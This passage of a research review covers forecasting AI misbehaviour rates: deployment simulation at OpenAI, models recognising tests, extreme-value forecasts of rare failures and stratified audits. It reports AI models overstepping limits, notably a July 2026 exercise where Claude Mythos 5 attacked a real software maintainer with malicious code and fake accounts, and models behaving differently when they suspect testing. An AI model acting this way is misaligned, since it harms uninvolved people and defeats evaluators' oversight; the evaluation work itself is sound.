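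The simulation's failure to beat the assumption of no change depends heavily on one category, fabricated facts. The scoring rule gives more weight to common behaviours, so an error by the same factor counts about 70 times as much for fabricated facts as for extremism. Without fabricated facts, the average score would have favoured the simulation. The simulation did better in 11 of the 20 categories, so the data don't show whether it is better or worse than assuming no change.

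Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation had a smaller error than assuming no change in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. But this comparison selects categories by their outcome, which nobody knows before a release. Assuming no change is by definition wrong by at least that factor in all of them. The simulation had the smaller error in only three of the other nine categories. The comparison with Challenging Prompts is fairer in this respect, because looking only at large changes puts neither method at a disadvantage.

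Across the three releases, the study's forecast and real rates have a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. But almost any sensible forecast would correlate strongly with the real rates, because some behaviours are a hundred times as common as others and stay that way from model to model. For GPT-5.4, the correlation calculated from the published rates is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for reusing GPT-5.2's rates as the forecast. The median error is about 1.5-fold for both.

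### Different traffic or a poor simulation

A forecast can fail because users send the new model different messages, or because the simulated model behaves differently from the released one. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues also ran GPT-5.4 on conversations that users had begun with GPT-5.4. The ratio of the forecast to the real rate R then splits into two factors:

r(5.4 → 5.2) / R = [r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4 → 5.4)] × [r(5.4 → 5.4) / R]

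The first factor changes only the traffic, and the second changes only the setting in which the model runs. One can be too high and the other too low, so a forecast may be accurate only because the two errors cancel.

The largest errors came mainly from the simulation. With a perfect simulation, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold, so the simulation accounted for a factor of at least eight in the 21-fold error on calculator hacking. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated replies with software different from what serves ChatGPT, a problem they have since fixed.

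Tools are a harder problem. An AI agent may call hundreds of them in one task, reading files that have since changed or sending requests over a network. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model simulate the tools' responses, using about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI's employees. They then showed a judge a real and a simulated continuation and asked which was real. At first the judge picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would give, when the simulating model had access to the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, past tool responses and read-only network services.

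Users may adapt to a new model more than the small traffic error suggests, because the researchers measured real rates between one and three weeks after GPT-5.4's release, and people may need longer to learn which wordings work. In the earlier releases, rates also typically varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next, although OpenAI's changes to its system prompts may explain part of that. The researchers concluded that using the most recent conversations would probably have been better than sampling a long period.

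### Missing conversations and a public substitute

The target population is narrower than all ChatGPT use. The sample includes only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It excludes temporary chats, conversations with attached files, OpenAI employees, ChatGPT Enterprise customers, and all traffic from the coding product Codex and from the API, which other companies use to build on the models.

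The real rates after release are measured on the same filtered traffic, so a good match doesn't show how well the simulation predicts behaviour in the excluded traffic. People may well choose temporary chats for requests they don't want on record, and API customers write their own system prompts, which can greatly change a model's behaviour. The graders are also the same before and after release, so a match shows that the simulation predicts the graders' labels, including their mistakes.

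Outsiders can't repeat the study because OpenAI's conversations are private. As a substitute, Williams and colleagues tried WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, whose users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for letting researchers publish their conversations. The new models responded to 100,000 of these conversations. Predictions based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent OpenAI traffic, and they were right 63.9% of the time about which of two models would misbehave less.

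That is well above chance but not very reliable. An outside auditor would usually lack the model's private reasoning, which the graders used to detect misconduct such as fabricating facts. Without it, the average error for such misconduct rose from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold, although chance could explain that difference. WildChat may also suit OpenAI's models better than other companies', since its conversations were with older versions of ChatGPT.

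### Behaviours too rare for the sample

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) says that the method can't be expected to measure behaviours rarer than one in 200,000 messages. The minimum rate is higher for behaviours nobody had thought to track. Williams and colleagues registered the hypothesis that GPT-5.4 would show no new kind of misconduct in more than about 2.9 of every 100,000 turns. A behaviour at that rate should appear about 20 times in their 700,000 conversations, and has only a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. With up to ten such behaviours, the chance that at least one appears fewer than ten times is at most 5%.

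They found no new behaviour, but this result depends on the search never overlooking one that appears ten times. Even then, a behaviour just below the limit could occur more than 28,000 times in a billion turns. Oversampling likely failures and then correcting for it could lower the limit, but only for failures that some old conversation can trigger.

Difficult prompts are still useful for finding failures. GPT-5.4 failed 21% of the Challenging Prompts on harassment, so 100 of them yield about 21 failures. Finding as many in ordinary traffic would take around 33,000 turns. Developers need such examples to repair a known fault, and the average rate of a harm is irrelevant when it is so serious that one case is too many. Replaying old conversations also doesn't show what an attacker will do after studying the new model. A random sample has an advantage for studying ordinary behaviour, since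 GPT-5.2 classified simulated traffic as a test about as rarely as real traffic. In a forum post, Williams and colleagues call the method a complement to traditional tests, and argue that safety evaluations should be "forecasts with post-release scorecards" as well as difficult tests.

### From the GPT-5.4 pilot to GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI has kept using both methods but has been slower to publish checks of its forecasts. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) contains new forecasts for ChatGPT traffic but doesn't check the earlier ones for GPT-5.5. OpenAI considered a fair comparison infeasible because it had changed the simulation so much since the GPT-5.5 forecasts, and it said it would prioritize such checks in future.

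The newer forecasts come mainly from comparing a simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol with one of GPT-5.5, both on GPT-5.5's traffic. If the simulation distorts both models equally, the distortion cancels. Using this method, OpenAI expected disallowed sexual content to rise by 40%, from 0.05% to 0.07% of turns, and disallowed replies about mental health to fall by about as much. It used a 10% significance threshold without correcting for the number of categories. At that threshold, 20 categories with no real change would produce up to two false alarms on average, so some of the reported changes may not be real.

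OpenAI also replayed GPT-5.5's own traffic with GPT-5.5 and compared the result with what had actually happened. The median error was 1.2-fold for disallowed content and 1.5-fold for misconduct. These figures include only error from the simulation, and changes in traffic would add to it. OpenAI also partially checked a forecast for its employees' coding work. The simulation showed GPT-5.6 Sol taking seriously unwanted actions more often than GPT-5.5, and monitoring of real use inside the company showed increases of similar size.

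For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI again reported results on Challenging Prompts and from a simulation of employees' coding tasks, but the card's sections on model safety and alignment give no forecast for ChatGPT traffic. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an October update, still includes Challenging Prompts. In December, *How we measure alignment* (2026) listed deployment simulation alongside fixed tests and adversarial auditing.

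The apparent size of Astra's improvement depended heavily on the choice of inputs. On 54,218 simulated coding tasks, the monitor flagged 34 serious actions by Astra, a little under half the 73 it flagged by GPT-5.6 Sol. In workplace tests designed to create opportunities for harm, the rate of bad outcomes fell more than fivefold, from 18.8% to 3.4%. OpenAI had repeatedly revised another test, which involved a message board with improper instructions, to bring out misbehaviour. In that test, the share of runs in which the model followed the instructions fell from 52% to zero.

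These tests cover different behaviours, so their results needn't agree. The simulation suggests that serious overreach on OpenAI employees' coding tasks has roughly halved, whereas a reader who saw only the message-board test would think OpenAI had eliminated a fault. But in the simulation, the monitor also flagged Astra more often than its predecessor for searching for credentials.

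## Models that recognise selected inputs as tests

In the identity at the start, each input has a fixed chance of producing misconduct, so selection can only change the mix of inputs. But an input written to provoke misconduct also gives the model a clue that it is being tested. An email assistant that finds an executive's affair and a plan for its own shutdown in the same inbox on the same day is probably in a test, and a capable model can recognise this. Such recognition, stated or not, is called evaluation awareness. If it affects the response, selection distorts the measured rate in a second way.

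### How strong the clue is

Suppose one in 1,000 of a model's inputs is a test, and one type of scenario makes up 20% of the tests but only one in 100,000 real conversations. Ten million inputs would then include 10,000 tests, 2,000 of them of this type, and about 100 real conversations of this type. An input of this type would therefore have a 2,000 in 2,100 chance of being a test, or about 95%.

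The same calculation in odds is

odds of a test = (tests / real inputs) × (scenario's share of tests / its share of real inputs)

which comes to 1/999 × 20,000, or about 20 to 1. If real conversations are the target population, the 20,000 is the selection weight s(x)/E[s] from the opening identity. The harder a tester selects, the more the input gives away. For the chance of a test to fall to one half, the scenario would have to occur in about one in 5,000 real conversations, 20 times as often as it does.

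Importance sampling can correct for a test containing far too many of these scenarios, but it assumes that the model responds to the real version of each scenario as it did to the test version. That assumption is safe only if the two are word for word the same, because the model then has no way to tell them apart. Test versions usually contain some telltale sign that real ones lack, such as an inbox with no junk mail. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the test versions, because it usually recognises them as tests, and in 30% of the real ones. Reweighting gives an estimate of one failure in 10 million conversations, when the true rate is 30 in 10 million. Changing the weights can't fix this, because the test data don't include the model's responses to the real versions.

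### Detecting a test, mentioning it and acting on it

A model that can identify a test when asked may never mention it unprompted, and mentioning it may not change how the model behaves. In their June 2026 paper, Williams and colleagues measured detection and mention separately for GPT-5.2. To measure detection, they had fresh copies of the model classify finished transcripts as real traffic or tests. They also used one monitor to search the model's private reasoning for statements that it was in a test of its alignment, and another to search for metagaming, their term for any reasoning about the process overseeing the model.

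| Inputs | Classified as a test when asked | Mentions an alignment test unprompted | Reasons about oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated deployment | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (software repair) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |

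Tests for reward hacking tempt a model to cheat for a better score. Simulated deployment, in which the model continues users' old conversations, came close to real traffic on all three measures. The largest gap was in unprompted mentions, which appeared in roughly 21 conversations versus 54 in samples of about 300,000.

The near-perfect detection rates are less impressive than they look, because the classifying copies relied mostly on obvious format cues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. They also mistook 5.4% of real conversations for tests, often because a user was informally trying out the model or wanted help with homework. If one input in 1,000 is a test, a verdict of "test" from such a classifier is right less than 2% of the time. A model's unprompted mention that it is being tested is far stronger evidence, and at the same rate would be right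 about 60% of the time if the tests were all for scheming.

Williams and colleagues took the classification method from *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, a 2025 study by Joe Needham and colleagues. The study found that leading models distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use substantially better than chance. This finding concerns only the ability to detect a test, and a model with that ability could still behave identically in both settings. The finding therefore doesn't establish that safety tests can't be trusted, though people often cite it as evidence of that.

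A model's silence about a test isn't evidence that it failed to notice. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) examined the internal activations of six open models and found a direction in each that separates test prompts from real users' prompts. At the best layer, this direction correctly ranked a pair containing one of each more than 70% of the time, although it may partly track writing style. Yet at least 93.9% of the models' responses to an honesty test showed no sign of awareness, and the strength of the internal signal hardly predicted which prompts would lead a model to mention a test. The rank correlation was below 0.19 in every model and layer, and mostly no better than for a random direction. This is partly to be expected, because there were so few mentions to predict.

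### Suppressing and inducing the belief

Models tend to refuse harmful requests more often in responses where they mention being tested. This alone doesn't show that awareness of a test causes refusal, since a blatantly harmful request could prompt both. Researchers have therefore tried to directly change models' beliefs about whether they are being tested.

The simplest way to check whether recognising a test changes how a model behaves is to tell the model it is being tested. *Value Leakage* (2026), a study of how models' own values bias their answers, began every prompt with a note saying that the prompt was part of an evaluation designed to test the model's behaviour. The models then mentioned testing more often, and their bias fell greatly. The paper infers that hidden awareness of being tested is unlikely to have caused the original bias, because a model that already believed it was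 being tested should not have reacted to the note. This is reasonable, but the note also tells the model that its conduct is being examined, so it may have worked partly as an instruction to be careful.

Suppressing a model's belief that it is being tested is harder. Earlier experiments added or subtracted a direction in a model's activations and found that its compliance with harmful requests changed too. Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, argue that the same direction may affect refusal directly, in which case we can learn little about awareness from these experiments.

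Researchers compared how active a model's neurons were in sentences where it wrote that it was being tested and in the rest of its reasoning. They then held the activity of the 5,000 neurons that differed most at its ordinary average. This reduced the share of responses that mentioned a test from between 12.6% and 51.8%, depending on the model and the benchmark, to at most 1.4%. Doing the same to randomly chosen neurons had little effect.

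One of the models, QwQ-32B, also began to refuse fewer harmful requests. Refusals fell even in responses that didn't mention a test, and the loss of such mentions explained only 4–10% of the drop, so the drop alone doesn't show that the model had been refusing because it knew it was in a test. When Feng and colleagues repeated the experiment while preserving the part of the neurons' output that promotes refusal, about half of the lost refusals returned, but the mentions of a test did not. About half of the drop therefore came from direct interference with refusal. The rest could come from the loss of an unspoken belief that it was in a test, or from some other side effect.

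### The July 2026 incident, replayed

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The model had internet access, and its usual cyber safeguards were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into approving it.

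Mythos 5 had called the people it was attacking "personas", so an obvious explanation was that it mistook them for part of the exercise. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that when the institute disclosed the incident in August, it was not yet sure how far the agent had believed it was in a fictional scenario.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this explanation in replays that the institute published in October. During a long task, a model periodically summarises its work and continues from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the malicious submission, removed misleading words such as "persona", and added up to 16 clarifications. These stated or suggested that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise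 and that the internet was real. The researchers then let the model continue from the edited summary, with another program imitating its tools so that nobody could be harmed.

The clarifications changed Mythos 5's answers about the attack but didn't stop it from attacking. With about four clarifications, it usually answered, when asked separately, that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Even with all 16, it continued the attack in all 25 replays. Adding an instruction, in a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", cut this to three of 25. Five other models also often attacked in situations where they said, if asked, that a real person would be harmed. For three of the five, this gap between answers and actions mostly disappeared when they were asked only whether the maintainer was real.

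If a mistaken belief had caused the attack, correcting it should have stopped the attack. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that the causation was partly reversed, and that Mythos 5 reasoned its way to the belief that would let it finish the task. For instance, it treated a file of instructions for AI coding assistants as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent, though human programmers keep such files too. All the clearly invalid arguments they found supported the view that the maintainer was simulated. Because the maintainer was real, sound arguments were available for the other side, which makes this one-sidedness weaker evidence. Stronger evidence is that Mythos 5 gave invalid arguments more often than less capable Claude models did.

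Like the 96% blackmail rate, the 25 out of 25 result comes from one selected situation, the moment in the worst of 43 runs when the attack was ready. To test whether the behaviour was more general, the researchers built 100 other hacking exercises, all simulated. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. The rate was 1% for Claude Opus 5, 0.3% for Mythos 5.1, and zero for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5.

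### Better because watched, worse because fictional

A model may behave better than it otherwise would if it thinks someone is checking its conduct, and the test will then understate misconduct. If a model thinks its targets don't exist, a belief researchers call simulation awareness, it may behave worse and the test will overstate misconduct. The results of the 100 exercises may include both errors, from different models.

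The newer Claude models attacked far less than Mythos 5, but they also suspected an alignment test far more often. Mythos 5 raised the possibility in only 2% of runs, and identified the purpose 45% of the time when asked afterwards. For recognition alone to reduce the attack rate from 60% to 1%, a model would have to recognise about 98% of the exercises and refrain from attacking in all of those. That is demanding, but GPT-5.2 could identify conventional tests at that rate.

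Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), which covers separate incidents, reports that biased reasoning has decreased across the company's models and hypothesises that changes in training are the cause. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently attribute the lower attack rates to better alignment. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) presents the two organisations as disagreeing, though both causes could be at work. GPT-5.5's zero attack rate has a different explanation. In its reasoning, the model mostly cited practical obstacles, so it might well have attacked in an easier exercise.

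The opposite error is most likely with Astra. In 89% of runs, it correctly stated that its tool results were fabricated, so its 32% attack rate may overstate what it would do to a real project. Even so, the attacks went beyond its instructions.

However, models also make such statements when nothing is simulated. OpenAI's September 2026 addendum to the Astra system card, on GPT-6.1 Sol, gives a simulation-awareness rate of 0.76% in real traffic inside the company. At that rate, a model that lowers its standards when it thinks it is in a simulation might do so on live systems in 7,600 of every million real sessions. Anthropic's assessment covers four cases of this kind. Claude was told in an outside partner's exercises that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet, and it gained unauthorised access to other organisations'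 systems. Anthropic adds that its audits before release had not indicated misalignment this severe.

Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to treat misconduct as important evidence even when the model describes the scene as simulated. This advice seems right if the aim is to show what a model can do, but not if it is to estimate how often Astra would attack real people.

Evaluators could discard the runs in which a model mentions a test, but this also selects runs by how the model responded. Suppose a model reasons carefully in half its runs, notices the test and does no harm. In the other half it is hasty, notices nothing and misbehaves 40% of the time. The overall rate of misbehaviour is 20%, but discarding the runs in which the model noticed the test raises it to 40%. If careful reasoning would also have prevented harm in real use, 20% was the correct rate. An outside evaluator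 instead declined to assess one model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested too often for the results to be reliable, according to a 2026 Anthropic system card cited by Heidari and colleagues.

### What realistic tests can fix

Better simulation can remove the format cues that let models recognise conventional tests. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, built an environment for alignment tests whose transcripts the tested models could not reliably distinguish from real deployment records. If a model can't find the difference even when asked to look for it, format is unlikely to be changing its behaviour much.

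Adding realistic detail to a scenario doesn't make it more common in real use. In the 95% example, a scenario copied from a real company's records would still be a test 20 times out of 21. Replaying ordinary conversations avoids this problem, but a random sample of 100,000 would contain only about one scenario of the kind the tester wants to study. Testers can compromise by using milder temptations. If the scenario occurred in one in 1,000 real conversations, the chance that it was a test would fall from 95% to about 17%. But the tester would then learn only about milder misconduct and would have to guess about serious misconduct.

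Making a test more realistic can also make it less safe. Live internet access made the July exercise more realistic than any simulation, but it also meant that real people became targets. The institute no longer enables internet access by default in its cyber tests. Testers have to fake anything a misbehaving model could damage, so a model is most likely to recognise a test in the situations where its behaviour matters most.

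## Forecasting the worst query from a small sample

Ordinary conversations give a model few clues that it is being tested, but a sample of them is usually too small to contain the rarest failures. Suppose a developer tries 1,000 queries and sees no failures. By the rule of three, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%, or 300 failures in 100,000 queries after release. The developer also can't tell whether those failures would come from many queries that each fail occasionally or from a few that fail nearly every time.

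*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) proposed a way to learn more from the same 1,000 queries. The method measures how close each query came to causing a failure, then extrapolates from the closest ones to a much larger number of queries.

### Measuring failures that haven't happened

A tester can estimate a query's elicitation probability p by sending the query many times, even if the first reply is a refusal. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it always chose its most likely next word. With 10,000 random samples per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

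Measuring a one-in-a-million chance by repeated sampling takes millions of responses. A method that needs less computation uses the probabilities that a language model assigns to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Multiplying the probabilities of the successive tokens in a chosen sentence gives the exact chance that the model will produce that sentence, even if it is one in a trillion.

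Jones and colleagues mostly used this method, which takes less compute, with one short sentence of harmful information per topic. It leaves out every other wording of the same information, so it can greatly understate the chance of a harmful answer. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) suggests that more direct estimates of elicitation probabilities could be used in the forecast.

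### Three quantities to forecast

Jones and colleagues forecast three quantities for n queries:

- Worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among the n queries.
- Behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold, such as 50%.
- Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure if the model answers each query once, or 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

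The worst-query risk and the aggregate risk can differ greatly. If each of 100,000 queries has a one in 100,000 chance of causing a failure, the worst-query risk is 0.001%, but the aggregate risk is 63%. If one query causes a failure 63% of the time and the others never do, the aggregate risk is also 63%, but the developer has only one query to fix.

### A straight line in the tail

The worst of 100,000 queries should have roughly the elicitation probability that one query in 100,000 reaches. A test of 1,000 queries only extends to about the one-in-1,000 level, so the rest has to come from extrapolation. Extending a trend in p itself could give a probability above 100%, so Jones and colleagues convert p to a score:

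ψ = −log(−log p)

With natural logarithms, ψ is about −2.6 when p is one in a million, −1.5 when p is 1% and 0.4 when p is 50%. It grows without limit as p approaches 100%, so any score corresponds to a possible probability.

Let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. The method assumes that, among the highest scores,

log S(ψ) = aψ + b

where a is negative because higher scores are rarer. At the score that one query in n exceeds, S(ψ) is 1/n, and its logarithm is −log n. Therefore

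−log n = aψ + b

ψ = −(log n + b) / a

The paper prints the last line with log n − b, which doesn't follow from the line before and appears to be a mistake. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the formula with a plus sign, as we do here.

Converting the score back to a probability gives

−log p = e^(b/a) × n^(1/a)

Since 1/a is negative, every tenfold increase in n multiplies −log p by the same factor, which is less than one.

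For example, suppose the top 1% of test queries reach p = 10⁻⁶ and the top 0.1% reach 10⁻⁴. The size of the exponent has fallen from 6 to 4, so each tenfold increase in n multiplies it by 2/3:

| One query in | Size of exponent | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.19 | 6.5% |

The forecast worst-query risk for 100,000 queries is therefore about 1.7%, although the worst query in a test of 1,000 would fail about once in 10,000 tries. The aggregate risk is higher, about 12% if the line holds, because many queries slightly less dangerous than the worst one add to it.

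Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, gives some reason to expect a straight line. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of a large sample follows one of three families of distributions, one of which, the Gumbel family, produces this kind of tail. Jones and colleagues argue for the Gumbel family partly by analogy with how a language model's errors shrink during training, and partly because it fits their data. Another model or set of queries may not behave the same way.

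### Tests on Claude models from 2024

The main tests covered Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models. For each of 19 topics on dangerous chemicals or biological agents, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 queries meant to elicit the harmful sentence. The researchers fitted a line to the ten highest scores among 100 to 1,000 queries, then compared the forecast with the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 other queries.

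The forecast of worst-query risk was within a factor of ten of the real value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Many of these errors would make no practical difference, because the probabilities of one exact sentence were tiny. In absolute terms, the average error was less than two percentage points. The average error fell from about 2.0 orders of magnitude with 100 test queries to 1.3 with 1,000.

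As a baseline, Jones and colleagues fitted a bell curve to all the scores, which is equivalent to fitting a log-normal distribution to −log p. The baseline's forecasts had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude and underestimated the worst-query risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the straight line.

An unbiased method would forecast too little risk about half the time. The straight line does so less often, so it tends to forecast too much. Schwarzer and Niekum trace part of this bias to the method plotting the highest test scores as somewhat more common, on average, than they are, which makes the fitted scores rise too quickly with n.

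Anthropic's summary of the work, *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, reports a better result, with 86% of forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 falling within a factor of ten. However, a pool of 100,000 queries is only large enough for one such test per topic and model. Average errors were also mostly lower at 90,000 queries than at smaller sizes, even though forecasting further ahead should be harder. The 72% figure is probably a better guide to the method's accuracy.

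Forecasts of the other two quantities were also more accurate than the bell-curve baseline. The average error for behaviour frequency was 0.8 orders of magnitude, compared with 3.7 for the baseline. For aggregate risk it was 1.3, compared with 2.5.

A smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku came closer to measuring real harm. The researchers sampled at least 100 responses to each of 10,000 queries per topic and counted those containing a key term. Forecasts of the worst-query risk were off by an average of 0.17 orders of magnitude, but errors on this scale can't be large when the probabilities are already high. When no test query reached 50% but a later one did, the method predicted this 75% of the time. This figure doesn't account for false alarms, so a method that always predicted more than 50% would score 100%.

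Jones and colleagues also tried queries that weren't attacks. They generated 100,000 system prompts for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, and gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions in which one option was to seek power, avoid shutdown or copy itself elsewhere. On individual questions, the forecast of the model's highest chance of choosing that option was off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the baseline. When they combined answers to ten questions, by averaging or in other ways, the forecast and the baseline were about equally accurate.

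The forecasts were less useful for choosing an attacker. With a fixed budget, a tester can buy many queries from a cheap model or fewer from a better one. The forecasts were right about which option would find the more dangerous query 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that won more often. They were right 79% of the time when the two options differed by more than a factor of 100.

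### Ten points and a long extrapolation

A line fitted to ten points is uncertain even if the tail is straight. The highest score among 1,000 queries is nominally a one-in-1,000 score, but the 95% range for its true frequency runs from one in 270 to one in 40,000. The slope estimated from ten scores also has a standard error of about 32%.

In the worked example, that uncertainty in steepness gives the one-in-100,000 query a 95% range from about 0.1% to 8%, around the forecast of 1.7%. For the one-in-a-billion query, the range is 3% to 84%. These ranges assume that the tester knows the one-in-1,000 level exactly, so the real ranges would be wider. Jones and colleagues suggest that forecasts for billions of queries need only slightly more extrapolation on the chart, but their tests did not go beyond three orders of magnitude.

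Fitting the line to more points reduces the noise but brings in more ordinary queries, where the tail may bend. Checking whether the tail is straight takes far more data. In *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, Zhou (2026) measured how toxic a small model's responses were, with and without random noise added to its inputs. With 100 scores in each tail, the noise seemed to make the tail much heavier, and the fitted curves passed a standard test. With 15 times as many prompts, the difference shrank about thirtyfold, to almost nothing. Zhou calculates that detecting a modest difference in tail shape takes around 1,570 tail scores per model.

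Jones and colleagues assume the tail's shape instead of estimating it. This removes one source of noise, but ten points are too few to tell whether the assumption is wrong.

### Kinds of query the sample missed

A forecast can also fail because the test contains no example of the most dangerous kind of query. Suppose one query in 20,000 belongs to a kind that makes the model fail half the time. A test of 1,000 queries has only a 5% chance of including one, but 100,000 queries will almost certainly include several. The worked example's forecast of 1.7% would then be about 30 times too low. This can happen even when the test is a fair random sample, and fitting a better curve wouldn't help, because the other queries carry no information about the missing kind.

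Schwarzer and Niekum looked for such errors on real WildChat prompts that the dataset marks as toxic. They defined a failure as a response that begins with an offensive word, and tested eleven open models with up to 32 billion parameters. For every model, the typical forecast was too low at some deployment sizes, by factors of 5 to 246, with no clear trend with model size.

Those factors exaggerate the usual error, because each comes from the deployment size at which that model's forecast was least accurate. The tests also had only 44 prompts, fewer than half the number in the smallest test set used by Jones and colleagues. In another experiment on WildChat, with 5,000 test prompts, forecasts were too high on average for four of five measures, including response length and toxicity. For the chance of an offensive first word, the average forecast was too low with 1,000 test prompts and too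 high with 25,000. A developer therefore can't correct the method by adding a fixed safety margin.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead, by training it so that a small test predicts its worst failures. In two artificial settings, this cut the squared forecast error by factors of 14 and about 60. On the toxic prompts, their first attempts left the models replying mostly with asterisks, but a gentler version reduced the error about threefold and left ordinary replies intact. They acknowledge that a model trained against a risk score may learn to lower the score without becoming safer.

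### When users learn which queries work

The forecasts by Jones and colleagues all assume that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution. This was true in their experiments because the same program generated both sets. The 72% therefore measures how well the method handles a larger number of queries, not a change in who is asking. Jones and colleagues say they didn't study such changes and that real adversaries may adapt to the model.

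*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* reports accurate predictions of the worst case on unseen queries, but in an even easier setting. The queries were 25 paraphrases of each of 309 harmful requests, split at random into 30% for the test and 70% for deployment. Almost every request had paraphrases in both parts, so the "unseen" queries included hardly any new requests.

A small change in who is asking can make a forecast badly wrong. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two distributions can be almost identical by common statistical measures and still differ by any amount in their one-in-n scores, if n is large enough. They also ran a game in which a model must keep a password secret, and the squared forecast error more than quadrupled when the test contained only the mildest family of prompts and deployment contained the others.

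Users who learn from the model's replies, like the attackers described earlier, create this kind of change. In the worked example, suppose someone finds and shares the query that works 1.7% of the time, and it makes up 1,000 of the next 100,000 queries. The worst-query risk is still 1.7%, so that forecast remains correct. But the expected number of failures rises from about 0.13 to 17, and the aggregate risk rises from 12% to nearly 100%.

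The worst-query forecast also fails once people improve the query. One harmful question had less than a one-in-a-million chance of getting a harmful answer from Phi-4, a small open model. Another model rewrote the question 25 times without aiming to get past a refusal, and the most effective version had an estimated 19% chance. In the worked example, random sampling would need more than 10 million queries to find one that dangerous, while someone who can see which wording works may need only a few dozen.

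Reweighting the test queries could correct for a known change in their frequencies, but not for a wording that nobody has tried yet. Jones and colleagues suggest repeating the forecast on live traffic after release, which would shorten the extrapolation and capture some changes in how people write. A daily sample of 1,000 conversations would include about ten with a wording used in 1% of conversations. A wording used in one conversation in 100,000 would appear in the sample about once every 100 days.

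## Searching for rare failures while keeping their probability

Extreme-value forecasts extrapolate beyond the worst query in a random sample. A tester can instead search for failures deliberately and still get an unbiased estimate of the failure rate, as long as the tester knows the factor by which the search changed each input's probability and divides that input's result by it.

### Auditing what the filter let through

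In the first section's example, a model fails on 20% of fragile prompts and 0.01% of sturdy ones, or 0.21% overall. A filter flags 5.85% of all prompts, and the model fails on 3.1% of those.

Now suppose the tester also draws a random sample of the unflagged prompts, the other 94.15%, and finds a failure rate of 0.031%. Weighting each rate by its group's share of all prompts gives

0.0585 × 3.085% + 0.9415 × 0.031% = 0.21%

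Statisticians call this stratified sampling. The tester doesn't need to know how the filter works or which model's failures guided it. The estimate would be the same on average even with a useless filter, because the filter's quality affects only how many prompts the tester needs.

With 10,000 prompts split evenly between the two groups, the standard error is about 0.028 percentage points. A random sample would need around 28,000 prompts to match that. The gain is modest because some failures are in the unflagged group, where testing 5,000 prompts finds only one or two. The most efficient split would put about 62% of the tests on unflagged prompts, even though each one is less likely to produce a failure.

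A tester who audited only the flagged prompts and assumed the rest were safe would report a failure rate of 0.18% and miss 14% of the failures. That error is small here, but the tester could not estimate its size from the flagged prompts alone.

### Inputs that the test never draws

Suppose 0.5% of all prompts are in Welsh, and the tester leaves them out because the filter can't score them. If the model fails on 40% of the Welsh prompts and 0.21% of the rest, its true failure rate is about 0.41%, but the audit will give an estimate of about 0.21%. Repeating the audit will give similar results, and making it larger will shrink the margin of error without correcting the estimate.

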